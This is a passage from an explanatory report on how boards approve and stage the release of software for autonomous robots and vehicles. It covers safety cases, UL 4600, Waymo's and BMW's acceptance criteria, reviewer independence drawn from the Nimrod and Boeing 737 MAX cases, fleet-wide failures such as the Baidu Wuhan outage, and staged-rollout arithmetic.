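| Three metres is enough | The calculation above | People walk towards the robot | Limit the speed to 0.8 metres a second where people walk |

Even without the doubt about posture, 3,000 approaches without a miss are compatible, by the rule of three, with the scanner missing one approach in 1,000. The board has to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a robot that meets people all day.

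Hawkins distinguishes doubts that *rebut* a claim from doubts that *undercut* it. A video of the robot bumping into a worker rebuts the claim that it detects people, because it shows the opposite. Discovering that all the test staff wore reflective vests undercuts the claim, because the robot may still detect people in dark overalls but the tests don't establish that it does.

In Hawkins's method, a developer can deal with a doubt in five ways: show that it is mistaken, change the design or the argument, give reasons to trust the disputed evidence, rely on a rule for using the machine, or monitor for the problem in service. When the developer relies on a rule or on monitoring, some of the evidence does not exist yet. For example, nobody can show a year of brake inspections before the robots have run for a year. The committee is then approving a promise to do this work, so it should check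 that somebody has the staff and budget to do it.

Hawkins also recommends separating the argument about hazards from arguments about whether to trust the evidence, such as those about the testers' qualifications. Safety cases that mix the two tend to be long and rambling, and a reviewer can miss how the machine might hurt someone.

### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The scope statement of the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence about the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety.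 For the warehouse robots, the safety case would also cover the route server, the wireless network and the procedure for editing the map. The developer must keep a log of hazards but may choose its own design process. UL wrote most of the detail for road vehicles but expects much of it to suit other ground vehicles.

Chapters 5 to 17, the core of the standard, list what a safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each clause has prompts, which the standard grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or "pitfall". The prompts help reviewers notice omissions. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards, which addresses the weakness of judging them one at a time.

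The draft of the standard that the standards committee voted on requires at least two measurements to support a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). These are how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The table above covers only missed people. A scanner that often detects people who aren't there would make the robots stop needlessly, and annoyed workers might find a way to switch the protection off.

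UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. The warehouse company could count how often a robot stops less than half a metre from a person, and treat more than one such stop in 10,000 as proof that the claim about stopping is wrong. Counting injuries alone would not satisfy the standard, which also requires indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues point out that staying below the threshold doesn't prove the claim, since a robot may go wrong in a way that nobody is measuring.

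UL's *Intent and key principles* makes clear that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety. Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes a safety case therefore defines what "safe" means in it. In principle, a company could write a complete and well-organised case for a level of risk that most people would reject. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), states in its scope that its requirements are necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

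UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer, to check conformity. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a blog post by one of the standard's main contributors. Experts from the development team assess the technical substance. A company that reports conformity has therefore shown that its argument covers the required topics, but the release board still has to decide whether it believes the argument.

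### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's approval guidelines show what a release board looks at in practice. In them, Favarò and colleagues list twelve acceptance criteria. Some cover how the software drives, and others cover whether staff have done the safety work properly.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the software avoids crashes that others initiate, compared with a reference driver | Performance |
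| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Performance |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles | Performance |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of breaking priority rules | Performance |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance |
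| High severity | Behaviour in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones | Performance |
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and put the resulting safety requirements in place | Process |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its check, and the risk from those that have not | Process |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time | Process |
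| Field safety | Whether the company can detect new dangers in service and act on them | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, how much harm it could do, and what staff have done about it | Mostly process |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each software bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause | Mostly process |

Favarò and colleagues name system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. Cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates, which they do not classify, depend largely on whether staff have found and dealt with problems.

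The criteria partly correct each other. A car that often stopped unnecessarily might do well on collisions, but it would fail on impeded progress, which also covers the kind of stranding that San Francisco's firefighters complained about. The high-severity criterion addresses hazards missing from the engineers' list. If engineers still discover a new kind of dangerous situation every week, the list is probably far from complete, even if the software handles everything on it.

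Process criteria cover things that driving results may not reveal. An unfinished hazard analysis, for example, might not affect the crash rate until a hazard it missed occurs. Process criteria are also easier to satisfy on paper, because a team can complete an analysis without doing it well. Waymo therefore also assesses the depth of its hazard analyses and how rigorously staff apply the method.

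Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before each evaluation cycle. Without that rule, a company could loosen a target after a disappointing result. If the warehouse company wanted no more than one needless stop in 1,000 trips and measured three, a manager under pressure could easily decide that three was fine.

The three tiers that handle a release also set its targets. The method owners recommend targets, the steering committee turns the recommendations into guidance, and the Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes. The board's members therefore commit to a standard before they see the results.

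Waymo considers a fully numerical total of such different risks unachievable at present, so the committee and the board weigh the twelve results together without a formula. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, though single events have blocked whole deployments. An earlier paper, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), says that a missed target delays approval. The board can allow for a miss that has an innocent explanation, but it could also rationalize one that matters.

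The 2025 guidelines give no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measurements to use. That order is reasonable, but for now outsiders know that Waymo has a pass mark but not how high it is, and an internal company board approves it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles, has published the structure of its safety argument without the evidence for its claims.

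### BMW's risk total

BMW does calculate a total. Its Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. Werling and colleagues use *positive risk balance* as the acceptance criterion, which means that switching the system on must reduce risk on average. If λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving, the requirement is

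k × λ(system) < λ(human),

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. The system must meet this condition separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. The calculation leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with simplified numbers. Human drivers in such traffic cause 1.5 severe or fatal injuries in ten million hours. Engineers then simulate a situation in which another road user enters the car's lane from congested traffic alongside. This happens about once in 50 hours and leads to a severe or fatal injury in 5.6 out of 100,000 cases, which comes to about 11 injuries in ten million hours. This one type of situation therefore causes more than seven times the injuries allowed for all situations together. The engineers then limit how much faster the car may travel than the neighbouring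 lane. They repeat the process until the total across all the hazard scenarios meets the criterion, and only then can they release the system.

This gives a committee something definite to check and shows which hazards contribute most to the risk. The sum is also more manageable because BMW's system works in a much narrower domain than a city taxi. But the sum includes only identified hazards, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. The simulation models limitations such as a sensor missing an object. It does not estimate the risk from ordinary software bugs, because engineers have no widely accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. BMW controls that risk through the development process in ISO 26262.

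To set the criterion, a committee also has to decide which human drivers to compare the system with and how large k should be. Waymo leaves more of the judgement to the end of the process, whereas BMW builds more of it into the model, where it may be harder for a reviewer to find.

### Why the verdict is rarely a plain yes or no

Evidence is usually stronger for some conditions than for others. The warehouse company may have recorded thousands of good stops in dry aisles but have very little data from ramps. If the committee could only reject the release or approve it everywhere, it would have to ignore either the good evidence from dry aisles or the lack of evidence from ramps. Favarò and colleagues therefore treat approval as a decision about both whether and how to deploy the software.

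For the warehouse release, the board has these options:

- **Reject.** The walking-worker calculation shows that the robot can hit somebody, and the engineers have no fix. The release goes back to them, and a corrected version will need new evidence.
- **Approve.** The evidence covers every site and task where the company wants to use the release, and the residual risk meets the criteria.
- **Approve with limits.** The robots may use the release in dry aisles at up to 0.8 metres a second but must stay off the ramps. The board may also restrict the number of robots or the distance they travel.

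If the committee rejects a release, the robots keep running the old version, so rejection is not automatically the cautious choice. If the new release fixes a fault that has already caused two near misses, a month's delay means another month with that fault. The committee should compare the new release with the software it would replace, as well as with the acceptance criteria.

Limits work only if something enforces them. Koopman and Widen point out that a pilot can decide not to fly in bad weather, but a driverless vehicle has to recognise for itself that it is leaving its operating domain and then respond safely. A rule that robots must avoid wet floors needs either a sensor that detects water or a worker whose job is to close the aisle. The 2019 pallet accident followed the removal of one such limit. Reviewers should ask who can change each limit and who would notice if it were changed.

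### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers start with the conclusion. Someone who has to show that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is called *confirmation bias*. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this argument in several papers, and *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) examines how regulators use such documents. Hawkins summarises two related complaints in Leveson's work, that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when it can no longer improve the product, and that they may treat it as paperwork.

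All of this happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

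The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was finished in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

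The team was asked to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A committee could have noticed the unfinished hazards by counting them. The 30 years of flying should have counted for less, because a good record, like Ariane 4's, supports a claim only about the conditions and failures it covers.

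The Nimrod is also an argument for safety cases, because Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. On that view, the fault was in how people did the work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) take a similar position. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research showing that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

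One reply is Hawkins's method, in which the developers stop after adding each level of the argument and look for defeaters, or ways it could be wrong. In Hawkins's example, the hazard log for an insulin pump contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers find records of patients reacting to the materials in earlier pumps, so they add allergic reactions to the log and to the argument. They also record the doubts they have answered so that reviewers can see what they considered, and a long safety case with no recorded doubts is a warning sign for a release board.

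Waymo builds a similar search into its safety case template. Each argument has a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers state an alternative and explain why they rejected it. The safety experts who write the case did not develop or carry out the methods they describe. The owners of those methods check the description for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

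These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. The insulin pump is a teaching example, and the account of Waymo's process comes from Waymo. A team can also fill a counter-argument column with objections it knows it can answer. Reviewers can test for this by raising a serious doubt of their own and checking whether the team had already considered it, or by asking which result would have led the team to recommend rejection. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system. Waymo's authors, method owners and bias reviewer also all work for the company whose software they assess.

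## How independent must the reviewers be?

Reviewers who work for the company that built the robot may be under pressure to approve its software on time. The company may have promised a customer a release date, and the reviewers' bonuses may depend on meeting it. They may also share the builders' mistakes. An engineer who believes that workers enter an aisle only from its ends will not write code or tests for somebody who climbs through a gap in the racks, and will not notice the omission when rereading them. A colleague from another team might catch that mistake but would still be under pressure to meet the deadline.

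### What counts as independent

In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent to carry it out and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular verdict, apart from their duty to use sound professional judgement. Competence belongs in the definition because a reviewer who can't follow a technical argument has to take the developers' word for it.

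Koopman illustrates the second condition with an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering gets a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time and will fire the assessor if it doesn't. Appealing higher up may not help, because even the chief executive could be out of a job if a late launch delays the next round of funding. The company could release unsafe software even though everybody in it might mean well.

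Taken strictly, the definition would rule out almost any employee, since everyone's wages depend on the company doing well. Somebody therefore has to decide which incentives are large enough to count as "substantive".

### Independence by degrees

Outside review is slow and expensive, so most standards require more independence where a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets the minimum for the assessor according to the worst likely consequence:

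| Consequence of failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A different person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A different person or a different department |
| Several deaths | A different department or a different organisation |
| Very many deaths | A different organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate if the design is complex or new, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. A loaded warehouse robot could kill one person, which puts it in the second row. If a learned controller steers it, the company should probably choose an assessor from another department.

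ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines four levels of reviewer independence, I0 to I3. I0 recommends that someone other than the author review the work, and I1 requires it. I2 requires a reviewer from outside the author's team, and I3 requires one from outside the department. The level depends on how dangerous the hazard is, and only the most dangerous class requires I3 for the overall safety assessment.

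Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, applies the same idea to individual tasks. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work, though that person can be a colleague on the same team. Software whose failure would be "major" has to meet 62 objectives, 5 of which require this separate check.

UL 4600 focuses more on the individual assessor. As Koopman describes its rules, assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must not have helped develop the product, and their management must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. An outside consultant may help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses independence by doing both.

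For life-critical systems, UL 4600 also requires *accreditation* of the assessor's independence. An outside organisation, itself accredited to judge assessors, must confirm that the assessor is independent. An accredited assessor can still be part of the company whose work it assesses, because ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, has separate categories for outside bodies and in-house units, and both can be accredited. A customer who reads "accredited inspection body" on a report should check which kind it was.

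All these schemes leave gaps. The ISO levels depend on the reviewer's place in the company, so a reviewer from another department can satisfy I3 while holding stock options worth millions that become worthless if the launch is late. That reviewer's manager and the developers' manager may also report to the same executive. Under UL 4600 the reviewer should at least disclose the options, but would still have a financial reason to approve the release on time.

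Competence is also hard to capture in a rule. Koopman describes a review board whose members understand operations and system safety well but know little about machine learning. Developers can easily tell such a board a story it can't fault. Not every member needs every skill. But if nobody on the warehouse company's board understands how engineers trained the robot's perception network, the board can't judge whether the network's test data resembled its training data.

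Independence also helps little if managers can ignore the verdict. Koopman asks whether assessors write their opinion down, and whether a negative one blocks the release, leads to a list of compulsory fixes or is only advice. If release requires a positive assessment, managers who want to meet the deadline have to help the product pass. Koopman suggests asking any company that points to an independent advisory board whether that board can veto a release.

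### Internal boards, paid assessors and government reviewers

| | Internal board | Paid outside assessor | Government reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Potentially everything, if staff pass it on | What the contract covers and the company supplies | What the law makes the company disclose, and what it volunteers |
| Competence | Knows the product best, but may lack some specialists | Knows the standards and similar products | Depends on the agency's budget and hiring |
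| Incentives | Pay and shares depend on the company | Wants the company's next contract | No share in the profits, but exposed to political and industry pressure |
| Power to stop a release | Full on paper, but executives may sit on the board or overrule it | Can refuse a certificate, which matters only if a law, customer or company rule requires one | Legally binding where the law requires approval |

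Waymo's Safety Board, with its company executives, belongs in the first column.

The best evidence about paid assessors comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

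Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much came from separating the auditor's pay from the client. Emissions are also easier to check than a safety case, because someone can measure the same chimney again. A robot company could still copy parts of the design, for instance by letting an industry body choose the assessor and paying a second assessor to recheck a sample of the work.

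A company can also combine inside and outside review. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe a German research project that built four driverless vehicles and showed them to the public on a test track, three of them with passengers. An outside certification agency attended tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against release. The project's own release committee then decided. Loba and colleagues found the agency valuable but warned that its recommendation should not be the only reason for a release. The committee still had to read the documents thoroughly to guard against confirmation bias.

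### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on board were killed.

Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

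The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote a second account, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

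**How the FAA delegated the review.** US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, called authorised representatives, while they acted for the FAA. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. It had initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX two months later.

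Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at higher speeds and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to match. The FAA's reviewers were therefore partly working from a description of a much weaker system.

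**What the reviewers did not hear.** According to the House report, people at Boeing knew several things that would have mattered to the FAA:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to do so.
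- In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their notes warned that calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.
- In December 2015 an authorised representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The same engineer later raised a concern about repeated activation. Boeing's experts decided that pilots could cope, and the engineer did not take the concerns to the FAA.
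- On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider operating range and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. This is at least partly right. According to an inspector general's timeline reported by Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The information did not reach everyone at the agency who needed it.

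Neither group of reviewers met both of Koopman's conditions. An authorised representative knew enough to ask about the single sensor but depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the first flight that year, Boeing gave the aircraft's chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

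The FAA's engineers did not work for Boeing, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that there may have been too few of them and that some had limited experience with key technical parts of the programme. The agency was also under pressure. The House report describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

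The case also shows a weakness in basing the strictness of a review on the severity of the hazard, because the developer usually proposes the severity rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract an unwanted MCAS activation, so it did not rate the hazard as serious enough to require a second sensor. The FAA's acting head later agreed that MCAS was safety-critical. The same thing could happen in a warehouse if the company assumed that workers would always step out of a robot's way. It would then rate a failure to stop as minor and so avoid a stricter review.

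The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), a panel chosen by the transport secretary, called delegation appropriate and effective. It added that treating the MAX as a new design would not have made it safer, according to Air Transport World's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. One of its chairs said the committee had no specific examples of undue pressure, but also had no mandate to investigate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a middle position, that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. That seems right, since a delegated reviewer raised some of the best questions, but Boeing could dismiss them without the FAA hearing about them.

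The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software, new pilot procedures and a warning light for disagreement between the sensors. A separate panel had examined the new version of MCAS, and its findings are in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The panel's experts came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre, and none had worked on the original certification.

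Congress changed the certification law the following month. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, lists the main provisions:

- The FAA approves or rejects each person whom a manufacturer nominates to act on its behalf.
- Interfering with these people's duties, including by putting undue pressure on them, is unlawful.
- Manufacturers of large aircraft must disclose safety-critical information, including how automated systems can fail, and must keep doing so as they learn more. Each failure to disclose can cost up to $1 million.
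- The FAA has to check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related safety assessments.
- The FAA may not pay its staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

These provisions deal with most of what went wrong, although $1 million is a small fine for a company the size of Boeing. But in February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure that its delegated reviewers were adequately independent. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and two remained open in June 2026, one of them about the rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft.

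An expert panel created by the new law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated reviewers in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But more than three years after the law passed, Boeing managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about reviewers' salaries and whom to furlough.

### Does independent review find more faults?

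Accidents like these suggest that a lack of independence can be dangerous, but they can't show how many faults an independent reviewer would find. Estimating that requires comparing similar projects with and without an independent reviewer. Researchers have made few such comparisons, and the results conflict.

NASA has a programme for this kind of review, called *independent verification and validation*, with a centre in Fairmont, West Virginia. Its engineers check software for important missions while other teams build it. An early NASA study, *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984), compared two projects that had independent reviewers with two similar earlier projects that did not. All four produced software for spacecraft flight dynamics. The study found that independent review did not help the development process or improve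 the product.

Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation*. Two groups developed the same software, and only one had independent reviewers. That group found faults earlier, spent less time removing them and ended up with a more robust product. But with only one group in each condition, the difference may have come from the developers rather than the reviewers. The two studies cover six development efforts, all from the last century, so they provide little evidence of how much an independent reviewer would add to the approval of a learned robot controller.

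NASA's programme can also count the problems that its reviewers report. These counts show that the reviewers find real faults, but not how many of those faults the developers would have found later themselves.

There is more research on software inspection, in which people read code or designs line by line. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the 1970s and later reported that inspections at the insurer Aetna found 82% of the errors in a program of about 4,400 lines. The figure comes from the method's inventor and covers a single program, but it suggests that careful reading can find most of the faults that are eventually discovered.

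Glenford Myers gave the same small program to 59 experienced professionals in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978). Reading the code worked about as well as running tests, and individuals' results varied enormously. The most effective methods used pairs of people who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. However, when Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to inspections of a commercial product, they found no significant difference in how well the teams detected defects.

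These studies are stronger evidence for having a second reader than for having an outside one, because the readers in most inspections are the author's colleagues. They also suggest that a release board could easily improve its review by having each member read the safety case alone and write down any doubts before the board meets, so that the first confident speaker doesn't decide what everyone else looks for.

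### The objection that outsiders know too little

A robot's developers may have worked on it for years, while an outside reviewer often has a few weeks. In the German project, the release documents ran to about 700 pages for each vehicle. At two minutes a page, reading one set would take more than 23 hours, and a reader might still miss omissions. Even a large panel can lack relevant expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had 28 members besides its chair, but according to its report, none had the expertise to judge whether the MAX was suitable for maintenance.

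But judging a design takes less knowledge than producing it. An outside engineer who couldn't design a flight-control system could still have asked the most important question about MCAS, which was what would happen if one sensor failed. That engineer would have needed to know that MCAS existed, how far it could move the stabiliser and that it relied on a single sensor. Disclosure would therefore fix much of the outsider's ignorance, so the duty to disclose may be the most important of the 2020 reforms. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reported the inspector general's finding that the FAA had relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant.

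Companies can also narrow the gap before the review starts. The German project's certification agency watched tests as they happened, and the engineers adapted the documents' language and structure for the people who had to decide. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that Boeing's delegated reviewers be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. It also recommended that manufacturers keep a safety group separate from the design organisation, with the authority to influence the design. Such a group has an insider's access and can tell the outside assessor where to look.

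For the warehouse robots, it would be sensible for the developers to explain the release, a machine-learning engineer from another part of the company to question them, and an outside assessor to have a veto. None of the reviewers' pay should depend on the release date. The outsider may be less disadvantaged with a learned controller than with ordinary code, because although the developers know more about the training data and test results, they often can't explain why the network chose a particular movement either.

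## Why does release to the shared network come last, and how is it controlled?

Even fully independent reviewers will miss some faults, and a shared network can install those faults on every robot within hours. Once the software is on all 5,000 robots, a situation that one warehouse robot would meet about once a decade occurs somewhere in the fleet every day. Because the robots run the same software, a single fault can affect all of them, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*.

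### How a shared fault differs from a worn part

Mechanical parts mostly fail one by one. If brake pads last about three years, four or five of the 5,000 robots need new ones on an average day, and mechanics replace them while the other robots keep working. When the first pads wear out, the company also knows to inspect the rest.

A software fault is present in every robot from the moment the software is installed. The robots may still fail at different times, because each has to meet the conditions that trigger the fault. If the software overlooks crouching people, one robot might hit someone on Monday and a robot at another site might do the same on Thursday. But if the trigger is a date, a message from the server or a lost connection, the whole fleet can fail in the same second.

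On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, and police blamed a "system failure", according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A help line staffed for occasional breakdowns is likely to fail when 100 cars break down at once.

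Accounts of the cause conflict. According to a Chinese column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as their rule for reducing risk required. The car news site Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). In both accounts, the cars behaved as programmed. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but dangerous when 100 cars do it on ring roads.

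The authorities stopped issuing new permits across the industry, so Baidu's competitors could not add cars either. They gradually resumed issuing permits after a safety review that ended in late June, as Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reported. Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan after about four months. A draft national standard completed in June requires driverless cars to use their onboard systems to handle a lost connection.

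An event outside the software can also affect a whole fleet. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) describes a power cut in late 2025 during which Waymo's cars treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops, the standard rule for drivers. The rule works well at a single junction, but with lights out across much of the city, groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at the same junctions, and the company suspended its service.

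### How long a small group takes to reveal a fault

Suppose the new warehouse release has a fault that makes a robot bump into somebody once in 10,000 robot-hours. By the rule of three, the robots need 30,000 hours to have a 95% chance of revealing it. The time this takes depends on how many robots run the release:

| Share of the fleet | Robots | Robot-hours a day | Days for a 95% chance of revealing the fault | Accidents a day, on average | Further accidents if a halt takes two days |
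|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 500 | 5,000 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 |

The fault shows up fastest in the full fleet, usually before the end of the first shift. The first accident comes after 10,000 robot-hours on average, whatever the size of the group, so starting with a small group delays it but doesn't prevent it. That average is reached on the 20th day with 50 robots and two hours into the first morning with 5,000.

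A small group helps most after that first accident. Somebody has to report it, engineers have to connect it with the new release, and a manager has to order a halt. If this takes two days, the full fleet will hit another ten people on average, whereas the 50 robots have about a 90% chance of hitting nobody else. A small group also limits the damage when the same event triggers a fault in every robot, because 50 robots that freeze at midnight block far fewer aisles than 5,000.

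Staged release can limit the accidents that follow the first one, but if the first could kill someone, the earlier stages must already have made such faults unlikely. The company should also watch for near misses as well as injuries. If robots come dangerously close to people ten times for every time they touch someone, 3,000 robot-hours, which fifty robots complete in six days, give a 95% chance of at least one near miss.

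Delaying the full release can also allow accidents that it would prevent. Suppose the release also fixes an old fault that causes one accident a day across the fleet. If the company kept the release on 50 robots for 60 days, the rest of the fleet would have about 59 of those accidents. If it instead ran the release on 1% of the fleet for two weeks and then on 10% for a week, the old fault would cause about 20 accidents. The new release would log 42,000 robot-hours in those three weeks, giving a 98.5% chance of revealing the new fault. Stopping after the two weeks at 1% would give only about a 50% chance.

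### A staged rollout, step by step

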